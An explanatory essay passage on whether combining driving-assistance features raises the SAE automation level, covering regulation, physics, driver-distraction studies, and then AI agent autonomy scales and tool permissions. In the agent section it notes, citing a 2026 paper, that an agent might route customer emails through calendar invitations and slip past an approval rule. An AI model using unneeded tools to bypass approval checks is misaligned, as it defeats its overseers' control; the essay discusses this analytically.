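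The case for ignoring coordination is that the levels describe the driver's role, and a driver using both features has to supervise them whether or not they share data. Tellis and colleagues thought this supervisory role might come less naturally to drivers than the Level 1 role, so they found it useful to identify which features can combine into Level 2, and therefore to separate Level 1 features from Level 0 features. A rule that left independent features at Level 1 would miss some cars whose drivers have this supervisory role.

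An uncoordinated pair of features leaves the driver an extra job. If the cruise control takes no account of bends, the driver has to slow the car before each one, whereas a driver whose car slows by itself only has to check that it does. J3016 covers both jobs with the word "supervise", so it gives both cars the same level. One could argue that the extra work justifies separate levels, but the same argument would apply to good and bad lane centering features, which J3016 doesn't distinguish by level either. A separate measure of performance would suit both cases better than another level.

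### How regulators treat the pair

J3016 is voluntary, but UN vehicle regulations set conditions that a vehicle type must meet for approval in the countries that apply them. Two of these regulations cover the motorway pair.

UN Regulation 79 governs steering equipment, including lane centering. *UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) governs driver control assistance systems, which provide sustained help with both steering and speed, and treats them as SAE Level 2. If such a system temporarily provides only one kind of control, as when lane centering disengages and cruise control stays on, it falls to Level 1. This agrees with the combination rule.

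But a car doesn't come under Regulation 171 just because it uses both kinds of control at once. A steering function approved under Regulation 79 stays outside Regulation 171, "even when a system is exercising longitudinal control at the same time", unless the manufacturer declares the function to be part of a driver control assistance system. In that case Regulation 171 applies, whether or not the function is also approved under Regulation 79.

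Two cars could therefore behave alike on the motorway, both at Level 2 under J3016, and still need approval under different regulations because of what their manufacturers declare. This approach somewhat resembles NHTSA's 2013 rule, since it depends on whether the manufacturer presents the features as one system. However, a declaration does not prove that the features coordinate well.

Regulation 79 has specific requirements for each use of automated steering. UNECE wrote Regulation 171 in more general terms to cover systems that go beyond those limits. Under Regulation 171, authorities also audit the manufacturer's documents and test the car on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer has to monitor the system after sale. The regulation also covers how the system interacts with the car's other assistance systems.

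Regulation 171 took effect on 22 September 2024, the same day as amendments to Regulation 79 that separate the scope of the two regulations. The United Nations (2025) has since notified countries of amendments to Regulation 171, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists more under review in May 2026.

China's grading standard separates Levels 1 and 2 much as J3016 does, according to a Leiphone article reposted on Sina. The standard calls Level 2 "combined driver assistance", where "combined" refers to the two kinds of control. The definition does not separately require the features to coordinate.

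That standard only classifies systems. A mandatory standard on the safety of Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that the industry ministry would take comments on the draft from 16 to 22 April 2026. The authorities approved the final version on 27 June. It will affect most new cars in China, where 70 per cent of new passenger cars in 2026 have combined driver assistance, according to the ministry's figures in Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

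The Chinese standard divides these systems into basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems and navigation-assisted driving, and sets safety requirements for each. A system that follows a route through junctions can fail in more ways than one that stays in its lane, but the driver's formal role is the same in both, so the regulator could not have decided which tests to require from the automation level alone.

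In an account published by the *Beijing News*, the ministry also compared its standard with Regulation 171. It said the Chinese requirements are more detailed on design conditions, detecting the driver's state and what manufacturers must tell users. They also add track tests with set conditions for passing. The ministry is describing its own work, but specific pass conditions at least leave less to the approvers' judgement.

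### The speed of the car and the limit of the steering

Steering and speed are separate parts of driving in J3016, but they are not physically independent. A car that follows a bend is constantly accelerating sideways, towards the inside of the bend. The acceleration it needs is

*a* = *v*² / *r*

where *v* is the speed and *r* is the radius of the bend. Because the speed is squared, a small increase in speed makes a larger difference to the steering.

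On a bend with a radius of 400 metres, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 900 / 400 = 2.25 m/s² of sideways acceleration. At 36 m/s (about 130 km/h), it needs 1,296 / 400 = 3.24 m/s². A 20 per cent increase in speed therefore raises the sideways acceleration the steering must produce by 44 per cent.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019) limits the lateral acceleration from lane-keeping steering in cars to 3 m/s², and each manufacturer specifies a maximum for its own system within that limit. This version includes amendments up to October 2018, and regulators have revised the lane-keeping provisions several times since, so the figure is a benchmark and may not be the limit for a car approved today.

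By that benchmark, lane centering could handle the bend at 30 m/s but not at 36 m/s. Its highest speed through the bend would be the square root of 3 × 400, or about 34.6 m/s (125 km/h). If the manufacturer had chosen a lower maximum of 2 m/s², the highest speed would be about 28.3 m/s, so even 30 m/s would be too fast.

Now suppose the driver has set the cruise control to 36 m/s and the road ahead is empty. Both features work as intended if cruise control, which in this case takes no account of bends, holds 36 m/s and lane centering steers as hard as its limit allows. If that limit is 3 m/s², the steering falls 0.24 m/s² short of what the bend requires, and the car drifts outwards by 0.12t² metres in t seconds, or about half a metre after two seconds and 1.1 metres after three. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so it would start to leave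 the lane after about 2.6 seconds.

This simplified case ignores the banking of the road and assumes that lane centering keeps steering at its limit. The feature may instead stop steering. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2022 amendment to Regulation 79 clarified that lane-keeping support may not be able to continue once the car has exceeded the system's boundary conditions. The driver might then have to do all the steering in the middle of a bend.

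The tyres usually have enough grip for the bend. On a dry road they can typically supply well over twice the sideways acceleration in this example, so a driver who takes the wheel can still get round. On packed snow they may supply only about 3 m/s² in total, which steering and braking have to share. In the usual approximation, the square of the sideways acceleration plus the square of the braking deceleration can't exceed the square of that total. A car using 2.25 m/s² to follow the bend would therefore have about 2 m/s² left for braking. If lane centering and cruise control each acted as if all the grip were available, together they could require more than the tyres can supply.

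Traffic can hide the problem until the car is partway round the bend. Suppose the car enters the same bend behind a lorry doing 25 m/s. At that speed, the bend requires a lateral acceleration of only 1.56 m/s², well within the limit. Partway round, the lorry leaves at an exit. Tellis and colleagues describe adaptive cruise control as resuming the set speed once the vehicle ahead has left the lane. The car therefore accelerates towards 36 m/s, and if the bend is long enough, the steering reaches its limit even though the bend has not tightened.

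A coordinated system would slow down first. Slowing from 36 to 34.6 m/s takes about 48 metres with gentle braking of 1 m/s². For a tighter bend of 300 metres, the car would have to slow to 30 m/s, which takes almost 200 metres at the same braking rate. The system therefore needs data on the bend well before the car gets there, from a map or from cameras with enough range. It also has to let the steering limit override the driver's chosen speed.

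Regulators and industry have discussed this link between steering and speed. AVERE's *UN R79* (2019), a proposal from a European electric-vehicle association, would have changed the sideways acceleration values for lane keeping and let a car under test change its speed in bends to stay within the maximum, but another document later superseded it. While experts were drafting Regulation 171 in October 2023, Norway submitted a paper on sideways acceleration and speed in roundabouts (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*), and the European Commission submitted a proposal on sideways acceleration.

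### When features interfere with each other

Software engineers call this kind of difficulty the *feature interaction problem*. Features that each work correctly alone can behave in unintended ways together. The classic examples come from telephones. Suppose a subscriber has both call waiting, which signals a second caller during a conversation, and forwarding when the line is busy, which sends that caller to another number. Each response is correct on its own, but the telephone exchange can't carry out both, so its designers have to choose one.

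That conflict is easy to see because both features handle the same call. The conflict in the bend is less obvious. Cruise control commands speed and lane centering commands steering, so neither cancels the other, but they interact through the car's motion. An engineer who checked only for contradictory commands would miss this conflict.

Interactions are also hard to find because there are so many possible combinations. Ten features form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and a given group may fail only at certain speeds or on certain roads. UN rules partly address this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2018 amendment to Regulation 79 requires auditors of complex steering electronics to check that the manufacturer considered interactions with other vehicle systems at the concept stage.

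Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues looked for such failures in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures Using Many-Objective Search* (2018). They tested two versions of an industrial self-driving system that combined cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. In both, additional software decided which feature's command the car should follow when the commands differed.

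The researchers ran the system in a simulator and used a search algorithm to generate traffic situations. Over many rounds, the algorithm scored each situation, kept the most promising ones and varied them. A situation scored well if it brought the system close to breaking a safety requirement, if it exercised a new part of the deciding software, or if that software overrode a safer command with a less safe one. The last criterion is specific to feature interaction and can expose cases in which one feature issued a correct braking command but the combined system did something else.

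Searches that used all three criteria found more than twice as many interaction failures as searches that used only code coverage or only closeness to failure. Engineers who knew the system confirmed that the failures came from real faults, which they had not found by analysing the features and their requirements. This is good evidence that competent engineers can miss interactions even when they have designed software to resolve them. It doesn't show how often such failures would happen on the road, because the search deliberately sought out bad situations. The study also didn't include lane centering, so it doesn't directly test the motorway pair.

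The combination rule does not account for interference between features, so a newly engaged feature can disrupt one that was working well and make the car less safe without lowering the automation level.

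## How do drivers behave when both features are on?

Some drivers look away from the road more and do more things unrelated to driving when both features are on, even though cruise control alone changes their behaviour very little. This is clearest in people who have had time to get used to the car, but in one large study, people who had borrowed a car for a month were less distracted with the features on than off. There is too little crash data to show whether using both features makes driving more dangerous.

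### SAE's note on misuse

User monitoring means checking whether the person is doing the job the system leaves to them, for example with a camera pointed at the driver's face. In the 2018 edition of J3016, SAE International concluded that monitoring is primarily useful at Levels 2 and 3. It wrote that evidence from the field "has not identified significant incidence of misuse or abuse" of Level 1 features. At levels above 3, the system can bring the car to a safe state by itself.

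The note is slightly odd, because drivers have the same duty to watch the road at Levels 1 and 2. It makes sense only if people neglect that duty more at Level 2. One plausible reason is that steering forces a driver to look up. Someone who reads a message for five seconds while steering will probably drift out of the lane, but with lane centering on, the car will usually stay in it.

The note cites no studies, though, and some research points to problems at Level 1 too. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, describe a 2004 experiment in which drivers using adaptive cruise control did better on a non-driving task but took longer to respond to hazards. They also cite a 2018 survey in which about 30 per cent of owners said they were comfortable doing unrelated tasks with adaptive cruise control on. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and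 repeat*, cite field studies showing that drivers using adaptive cruise control left longer gaps and braked more gently, but also did more non-driving tasks.

### Owners and borrowers

Dunn and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute used video from two groups of drivers around Washington, D.C. In one group, 30 people drove their own cars for about a year. In the other, 120 people each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks, after about an hour and a half of training. The owners knew and trusted their systems, while most of the borrowers had little or no experience with driving automation.

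For the owners, the researchers compared ten-second clips with a feature on to clips in which it was available but off. They matched each pair by driver, time of day, speed, and weekday or weekend. In the table, "steering feature" covers lane centering and lane keeping assistance, which the study pooled.

| Owners: what was on | Clips with a secondary task, off → on | Eyes off the road per 10 seconds, off → on | Eyes on something unrelated to driving, off → on |
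|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control alone | 53% → 52% | 1.29 → 1.43 s | 0.56 → 0.57 s |
| Steering feature alone | 45% → 46% | 1.43 → 1.17 s | 0.51 → 0.42 s |
| Both | 47% → 58% | 1.29 → 2.02 s | 0.43 → 1.06 s |

Only the changes in the last row are statistically significant. With both features on, the odds that an owner was doing a secondary task were about 1.5 times as high as with both off, and about 1.8 times as high for tasks that used the eyes or hands. The share of off-road glances lasting more than two seconds also rose, from 0.2 to 4.4 per cent.

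The borrowers behaved differently. They were doing a secondary task in 69 per cent of clips with neither feature on, 63 per cent with one on and 60 per cent with both. They looked away from the road for an average of 2.70 seconds per 15-second clip with neither feature on, 2.20 with one and 2.51 with both. They looked away for longer with both features than with one, but not longer than when driving manually. The researchers didn't match these clips as they had the owners' clips, so some of the difference may come from who was driving and where.

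Owners and borrowers also differed in speeding and drowsiness. Owners exceeded the speed limit by at least 10 mph in 11 per cent of clips with both features on and 17.5 per cent with both off. Borrowers did so slightly more often with both on (19 per cent) than with no features on (16 per cent). Signs of drowsiness were rare among owners but appeared in 5.4 per cent of borrowers' clips with both features on.

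Dunn and colleagues attribute the contrast to experience. They say drivers start in a "novelty" phase, in which they test the system and don't fully trust it, and come to over-rely on it later. One result among the owners fits this explanation. Leaving out the five who had owned their cars for less than three months when they joined raised the odds ratio for tasks involving the eyes or hands from 1.8 to about 2. But owners also differed from borrowers in their training and in driving their own cars, so the study can't show that experience made the difference.

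The study also wasn't entirely about Level 2, because several of the owners' cars had lane keeping assistance but not lane centering, and so stayed at Level 1 even with both features on. Drivers of the 12 Teslas, which did have lane centering, showed no particular increase in secondary tasks when the features were on. With both on, however, a larger share of their glances at unrelated things lasted over two seconds (9.3 per cent, against 6.7 per cent in the whole sample). The main result about secondary tasks therefore doesn't clearly hold for the cars that were certainly at Level 2.

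### Four weeks in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, ran a trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that avoids this problem. The trial used a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which combines cruise control with continuous lane centering. The car was therefore operating at Level 2 when both features were on.

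Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed ten volunteers in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to become disengaged. With cruise control alone, disengagement was similar to manual driving or lower. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the start of the study. It also reports a smaller increase with cruise control alone.

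The two accounts may differ because the trial included more than the ten Volvo drivers. An earlier report, *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2020), covered 20 volunteers, some of whom drove a Range Rover Evoque.

Reagan and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to three samples of ten, ten and nine drivers in the Boston area. Analysts coded video of driving on limited-access roads at speeds above 25 mph second by second, this time also counting activities such as eating and grooming. In the last two weeks, drivers had higher odds of distraction or hands-free driving when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In two of the samples, the odds rose from the first two weeks to the second two. Drivers in the third sample were already highly distracted in the first two weeks and stayed that way.

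The third sample differed in several ways, any of which could explain the early distraction. Its drivers had a version of the software that steered more continuously than the original and gave more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. Their training emphasised the benefits of the features, while the other drivers' training emphasised the limits. They were also more distracted across all kinds of driving, holding a phone for 9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.9 and 0.8 per cent in the other samples.

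These results cast some doubt on the idea that a month is too short for over-reliance to develop. The Volvo drivers also borrowed their cars and received training, and most had never used adaptive cruise control, yet their behaviour changed within four weeks. The Virginia study may have missed a similar change because it averaged over the whole month.

Hands-free driving is hard to compare between one feature and two. With cruise control alone, it will be rare because a driver who takes both hands off the wheel for long will leave the lane. One participant did go hands-free for more than 20 seconds at a time, but by steering with a leg. Drivers go hands-free more with Pilot Assist partly because lane centering makes it possible. Handling a phone is better evidence of distraction because a driver can do it in any mode.

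*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports the same results in a journal, but the driving took place between 2016 and 2019. Drivers of newer cars could look away more if the car steers better, or less if it tracks their eyes.

### Workload

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* found that drivers' workload was higher at Level 2, where they supervise both features, than without automation. People drove on real roads while doing a detection response task, in which a driver responds as quickly as possible to a simple signal, such as a light or a vibration. Slower or missed responses indicate that driving is taking up more of the driver's attention.

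The researchers took this as a sign that drivers may pay more attention to the road at Level 2. After six to eight weeks of practice, though, workload at Level 2 had fallen, at least on undemanding roads. This resembles the Volvo trial, in which drivers were careful at first and then relaxed. The researchers compared Level 2 with no automation, so their results don't show what the second feature added.

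*Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), a simulator study from the US Federal Highway Administration, suggests that help with speed can free drivers to watch the road more. From the second of four drives onwards, people whose cars controlled the speed generally spent more time looking through the windscreen than people whose cars didn't, whether or not the car also had lane keeping assistance. The researchers think these drivers no longer needed to check the speedometer so often.

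Older simulator studies found worse results, but not all of them concern Level 2. Dunn and colleagues cite three papers from 2014, including one by Joost de Winter and colleagues, as evidence that drivers respond more slowly and collide more often when automated speed and steering fail than they do in manual driving. Research from that period often calls the combination "highly automated driving", and some of the simulated systems needed less supervision than Level 2 does. Drivers who have been told they needn't watch the road will naturally respond late. The paper by Strand and colleagues is the most relevant of the three because it compared both features with adaptive cruise control alone. The Federal Highway Administration classes the combination in that study as Level 2, and drivers using it were more likely to hit a braking vehicle when the automation failed.

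### From glances to crashes

Level 2 systems often need supervision. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems*, a team from the American Automobile Association drove five cars from the 2019 and 2020 model years from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Something went wrong every 8 miles on average, or about every seven and a half minutes at 65 mph, usually with lane keeping. On a test track, the cars hit a staged broken-down vehicle in 66 per cent of runs.

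Extra glances away from the road don't necessarily all add the same risk. Dunn and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which the risk of a crash or near-crash doubled when drivers had their eyes off the road ahead for more than two seconds in total, but drivers then did nearly all the steering and speed control themselves. A car that keeps its lane and its distance may make a short glance away less dangerous, but it could make a long one more dangerous if the driver also needs time to work out what the automation is doing. SAE International accepts that drivers still watch the road well enough while briefly tuning a radio or adjusting the heating.

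Drivers also choose when to use the features. Someone who wants to answer a message may turn on both features first, but might have answered it anyway. In that case the features didn't cause the distraction, and may have made it safer. Matching by driver, time and speed doesn't correct for this, because video doesn't show what the driver was planning.

The two Virginia groups together had nine crashes in about 576,000 miles, too few to draw conclusions from, so the researchers also counted near-crashes, in which someone avoided a collision by, for example, swerving or braking hard. Owners averaged 0.23 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 minutes with at least one feature on and 0.20 with none, which isn't a significant difference. Borrowers averaged 0.20 with at least one on and 0.10 with none, a significant difference.

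The event rates did not follow the distraction shown by drivers' glances. Owners were more distracted with both features on, but their event rate was not clearly different. Borrowers were less distracted with the features on, but their event rate was about twice as high. Either glances are a poor guide to risk in these cars, or other differences, possibly road type, outweighed their effect. Among owners, 78 per cent of events with a feature on happened on motorways and similar roads, compared with 53 per cent of events with the features available but off.

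The published rates also combine driving with one feature on and driving with both on. Dividing the borrowers' events by their hours of use gives rough separate rates of about 11 events per 1,000 hours with both features on, 13 with one and 6 with none. These rates show no sign that two features were worse than one, but the rates for both and for one rest on only 13 and 11 events, and a few more or fewer would reverse their order.

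US federal investigators have found that inattention had a major role in several fatal crashes involving cars with partial automation, according to Reagan and colleagues. Investigations like these don't show how often such crashes happen, or how many crashes the same features prevented. Insurance claims cover far more cars, but they typically record which features were installed, not which were on. If cars with both features had fewer claims, the reason might be automatic emergency braking, which often comes in the same package.

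### Is the effect of two features more than the sum?

Even if people are more distracted with both features on, each feature might simply contribute its own share. For the combination to have an extra effect, the change with both on must be larger than the two separate changes added together:

extra effect = (change with both) − (change with cruise control alone) − (change with steering feature alone)

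For the Virginia owners, the share of clips with a secondary task rose by 11 percentage points with both features on, fell by 1 with cruise control alone and rose by 1 with the steering feature alone. Subtracting the two single-feature changes from the combined change gives an extra effect of 11 + 1 − 1 = 11 points. The same calculation for eyes off the road gives 0.73 − 0.14 + 0.26 = 0.85 seconds in every ten. On these averages, nearly all of the change appears only when both features are on.

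Dunn and colleagues didn't test for this extra effect, because they built a separate statistical model for each system. A rough calculation that treats every clip as independent gives a 95 per cent range of about −12 to +34 points for secondary tasks. For eyes off the road, the range is about −0.1 to 1.8 seconds, estimated from the published significance level and assuming the same spread for every system. Both ranges are mostly positive but include zero, so the data point towards an extra effect but don't establish one.

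The three comparisons also involve different mixes of cars. Teslas don't allow the steering feature to run without cruise control, so none of the steering-only clips show Tesla drivers. The Volvo has the same restriction, so its trial can show the effect of adding lane centering to cruise control, but not whether that effect is larger than the effect of lane centering alone.

A Federal Highway Administration study came closest to the right design. It divided 48 drivers into four groups, which drove with no assistance, lane keeping assistance, cooperative adaptive cruise control, or both features. In the first and last drives, a deer ran or a barrel rolled into the road. By the same formula, having both features added 25 percentage points to the crash rate in the first drive and subtracted 25 in the last. With about 12 people in each group, a difference that large could easily be due to chance.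 The researchers didn't test for an extra effect either. Because the steering feature was lane keeping assistance, even the group with both features was not at Level 2.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested the boundary between the levels more directly in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. All 96 participants drove a car with adaptive cruise control. The steering feature performed like lane centering for some participants and more like lane keeping assistance for others. The researchers separately varied whether training led people to expect a capable system or a limited one. Then, on a test track, the car left its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view.

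Neither the steering feature nor the training affected how quickly people responded. But on public roads, people whose training had raised their expectations took their hands off the wheel more, whichever steering feature they had. When the slow vehicle appeared, several drivers from across the groups left all the braking to the cruise control. After the surprise, people in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more.

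A proper test of the extra effect of having both features on would assign people to drive with neither feature, with each alone and with both, on real roads and for long enough to get used to them. It would need a car in which lane centering can run without cruise control, which rules out the Volvo and the Teslas in these studies.

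## Do more tool permissions make an AI agent more autonomous?

An extra tool permission makes an agent more autonomous when it lets the agent do, without approval, a step that a person would otherwise have to do. A permission that the task doesn't need expands what the agent can do but leaves the person with the same work. Some researchers' scales give other answers, mostly because they count what an agent can do as part of its autonomy.

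### The price-list example

The argument for classifying a car as Level 2 has three premises that might also hold for AI agents. The first is that a task has separable parts. The second is that engaging a feature in a car, or giving a permission to an agent, moves a part of the task from a person to a machine. The third is that the level depends on what the person still has to do.

Suppose a sales manager at a wholesaler has to update the company's price list and notify 200 customers after a supplier raises its prices. Her agent can always read the supplier's letter, the price list and the customers' addresses, but its other permissions vary.

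| Permissions | What the agent does | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Works out the new prices | Edits the list and sends the notice |
| File writing | Edits the list | Sends the notice |
| Email | Sends the notice | Edits the list |
| File writing and email | Edits the list and sends the notice | Neither step |
| File writing and email, with approval before sending | Edits the list, writes the notice and sends it once she agrees | Reads and approves the notice |
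| File writing, email and calendar | Edits the list and sends the notice | Neither step |

The first four rows follow the same pattern as the four combinations of cruise control and lane centering. Either permission alone leaves the manager one step, and both together leave her none. Having both also removes the small job of handing work between her and the agent. If the agent can only write files, she has to notice that the list is ready before she sends anything, and if it can only send email, she has to tell it when to start.

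To write the same comparison with sets, let *T* be the steps in the task, *G* the steps the agent's permissions cover, and *A* the steps that need approval. The manager does the steps in *T* − *G* herself and approves the steps in *T* ∩ *G* ∩ *A*. If the agent can write files and send email without approval, both sets are empty. Requiring approval before sending puts one step in the second set. A calendar permission adds only steps outside *T* to *G*, so neither set changes.

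When the agent needs approval, the manager is involved in the task again, this time as a reviewer. She can approve a single notice quickly. But if the agent writes a personal message to each of the 200 customers and she spends 15 seconds approving each one, she needs 50 minutes, which is probably longer than sending a single notice herself. A permission that requires approvals can therefore add to a person's work.

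The calendar permission doesn't affect her work on the price list, but it lets the agent cancel her meetings. The agent might also find an unexpected use for it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out that an agent can pick a more powerful tool than it needs while staying within its authorisation, particularly after another tool fails. If the email server went down, the agent could send customers the new prices in calendar invitations, and a rule requiring approval for email might not stop it.

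An agent that uses both permissions for unrelated tasks can do more kinds of work, but it is no more autonomous at either task than an agent with only the permission for that task. Suppose it saves a delivery rota on Monday and emails a job applicant on Tuesday. Each task needs only one permission, and having the other doesn't reduce what a person has to do in it.

Timing also matters less than it does in a car. The two driving features must run at the same time to reach Level 2, but the agent can complete its whole task by using one permission to edit the price list and then another to send it.

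### Testing the premises

The parts of an office task are less distinct than steering and speed control. With only the email permission, the agent could send the manager a finished table of prices, and editing the list would then only require pasting the table into a file. With only the file-writing permission, it could save a finished notice for her to send. A permission for one step can thus let the agent do most of another, whereas cruise control does none of the steering.

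Some parts of the task don't correspond to any permission, such as deciding how much of the supplier's increase to pass on, or noticing if the supplier has quoted prices per box instead of per item. Deciding to change the prices at all is like choosing a destination, which stays with people at every driving level, according to *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026).

The second premise, that each grant moves part of the task to the machine, is weaker for agents. A lane centering feature steers for as long as it is engaged, but a permission only makes an action possible. The agent may never take the action, may do it badly or may stop to ask a question. An agent that has permission to edit the list but cannot calculate the prices leaves most of the work to the manager.

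Whether the third premise holds depends on which autonomy scale is used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to define and measure agents, sorts autonomy scales by whether they describe the agent's task performance, the agent's role when working with the user, or the user's role. Only the last kind directly describes what the person still has to do.

### Scales of agent autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the clearest scale of this kind. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The user is an operator at Level 1, a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3, an approver at Level 4 and an observer at Level 5. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help, while a consultant advises an agent that does most of the planning and work. An observer can only watch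 or shut the agent down.

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs calculations all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency but less autonomy. To show that the two can vary independently, Feng and colleagues describe one research agent at all five autonomy levels, with the same model and tools throughout.

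On this scale, a manager who sends the notice herself is probably a collaborator, and one who only approves it is an approver. Removing the approval step doesn't necessarily raise the agent to Level 5, where the user is an observer and cannot contribute. If the agent still asks her for help when it gets stuck, it stays at Level 4. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses these levels but records approval requirements separately, including whether one approval covers all later actions and whether the user can withdraw that approval.

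Tools affect an agent's level more under the test that Feng and colleagues propose than under their definition. Evaluators would first run an agent without help, then add user involvement until it reached a set success rate. The less help it needed, the higher its level. An agent without email access can't finish the price-list task until somebody sends the notice, but with access it might finish alone. Its measured level would then rise, even if its developers hadn't changed when it consults the user.

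They also propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A developer who added a tool that can alter a database would have to renew the certificate, because the agent might now need approval in new situations. Adding a tool is therefore a reason to reassess the agent's level, but it doesn't necessarily raise it.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's driving levels more directly. At its level A.1, a system can do "a single automated task", and at A.2 it can do "a range of automated tasks" while the person it works for stays engaged. This resembles the step from one driving feature to two, but an agent's level depends on how one counts tasks. Updating the list and notifying customers could be two tasks or one. An agent that edits price lists and delivery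 rotas also does a range of tasks, even though both involve the same kind of action, whereas a car with two features that both control speed would stay at Level 1.

The agent with both permissions could also skip levels. Without approvals, it is closer to A.4, where a system does everything independently in certain circumstances. If the manager approves the notice, A.3 fits better, because the system relies on a person for critical decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separately measure efficacy, which is how much an agent can affect its environment and depends partly on the agent's tools. One new permission could raise both autonomy and efficacy on their scales.

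*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent's possible impact as part of its autonomy. It rates impact by the agent's actions and environment, and oversight by how the agent's parts interact, how it consults people and how well people can monitor it. An agent that can only converse gets the lowest rating for actions, one with preset tools gets a middle rating, and one that can run code gets the highest. Giving an email tool to an agent that already has a file-writing tool therefore leaves its rating for actions in the middle.

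The researchers tried the method on the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents. AutoTx had only preset tools but never consulted the user, while GPT-Academic could run arbitrary code in an unrestricted environment but always consulted the user. Tools and approvals can therefore vary independently in real software, though the individual ratings are uncertain. Agreement among the three raters was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Developers can add their own tools, which makes it hard to tell from the code what actions are possible. The researchers left open whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several tools. They suggested the answer might depend on which actions need approval.

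*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases an agent's level of autonomy on how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the second-highest level, developers decide which functions exist, while the model decides which to use, when and how. An agent that can choose between two functions is at the same level as one that can choose among twenty. The paper lists the number of areas an agent can work in, such as email and calendars, separately under "versatility". At the top level, the model writes and runs new code, so permission to run code could raise an agent's level even though permission to send email doesn't.

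### Newer scales and combined permissions

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) criticises scales modelled on driving for merging what a system can do with what people permit it to do. This is only partly fair to J3016, under which a very capable system stays at Level 2 if its manufacturer designed it for a supervising driver. The paper's own framework, developed at ExxonMobil, has five levels of capability and five of allowed autonomy. Capability sets the highest level of autonomy that an organisation may allow, but the organisation can choose a lower one.

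At level A3, each of an agent's actions must be reversible, have approval, or come with some way of limiting the damage. At A4, people set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions, even irreversible ones. An agent that edits the price list and sends email without approval is at A4, because the manager can restore an old price list but can't unsend an email. If the agent needs approval to send email, it can stay at A3.

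The scales give different results for the price list. These placements are interpretations, because none of the papers uses this example. The middle column assumes that the agent needs no approvals.

| Scale | Adding email to file writing | Removing approval before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Rises, because the manager no longer does a step | Can stay at Level 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Rises from A.1 if editing and sending are separate tasks | Rises from A.3 to A.4 |
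| Cihon and colleagues | Rating for actions stays the same | Rating for human involvement rises |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Zheng and colleagues | Rises from A3 to A4, because the agent can't unsend email | Rises from A3 to A4 |

Several other scales also use approval to separate levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy "independently from action permission", so an agent with permission to send email could be at A2 if it needs approval each time or at A3 if it doesn't. In *Soei* (2026), a coding agent that edits files moves from L1 to L2 when it no longer needs approval for each step. On the J3016-inspired scale in *Data Agents* (2026), however, access to tools can itself raise the level, because an agent reaches L2 by gaining the ability to interact with its environment, including databases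 and other software.

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, addresses combined permissions more directly. It requires a decision covering everything an agent may do, including which actions it may take at the same time, in what order and with what total effect. Approving file writing and email in separate reviews would therefore not be enough. The autonomy level still depends on whether the agent's actions need approval. Every consequential external action needs approval at level 2 but not at level 3.

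*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the question to several agents. It defines an agent's "effective autonomy" to include the actions of other agents that it can influence. One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads or the two can exchange messages, and if their permissions reach far enough across the organisation to pass a threshold set by the organisation's security policy.

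Suppose the wholesaler uses one agent to edit the list and another to email customers whenever the list changes. Neither agent has both permissions, but together they complete the task without the manager. If the threshold is low enough, Parisel would count sending email as part of the first agent's effective autonomy. His measure is closer to scope of action than to autonomy, because it would give the same result even if the manager had to approve every message. But it does identify a combination that she could miss if she checked each agent's permissions separately.

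### Where the analogy strains

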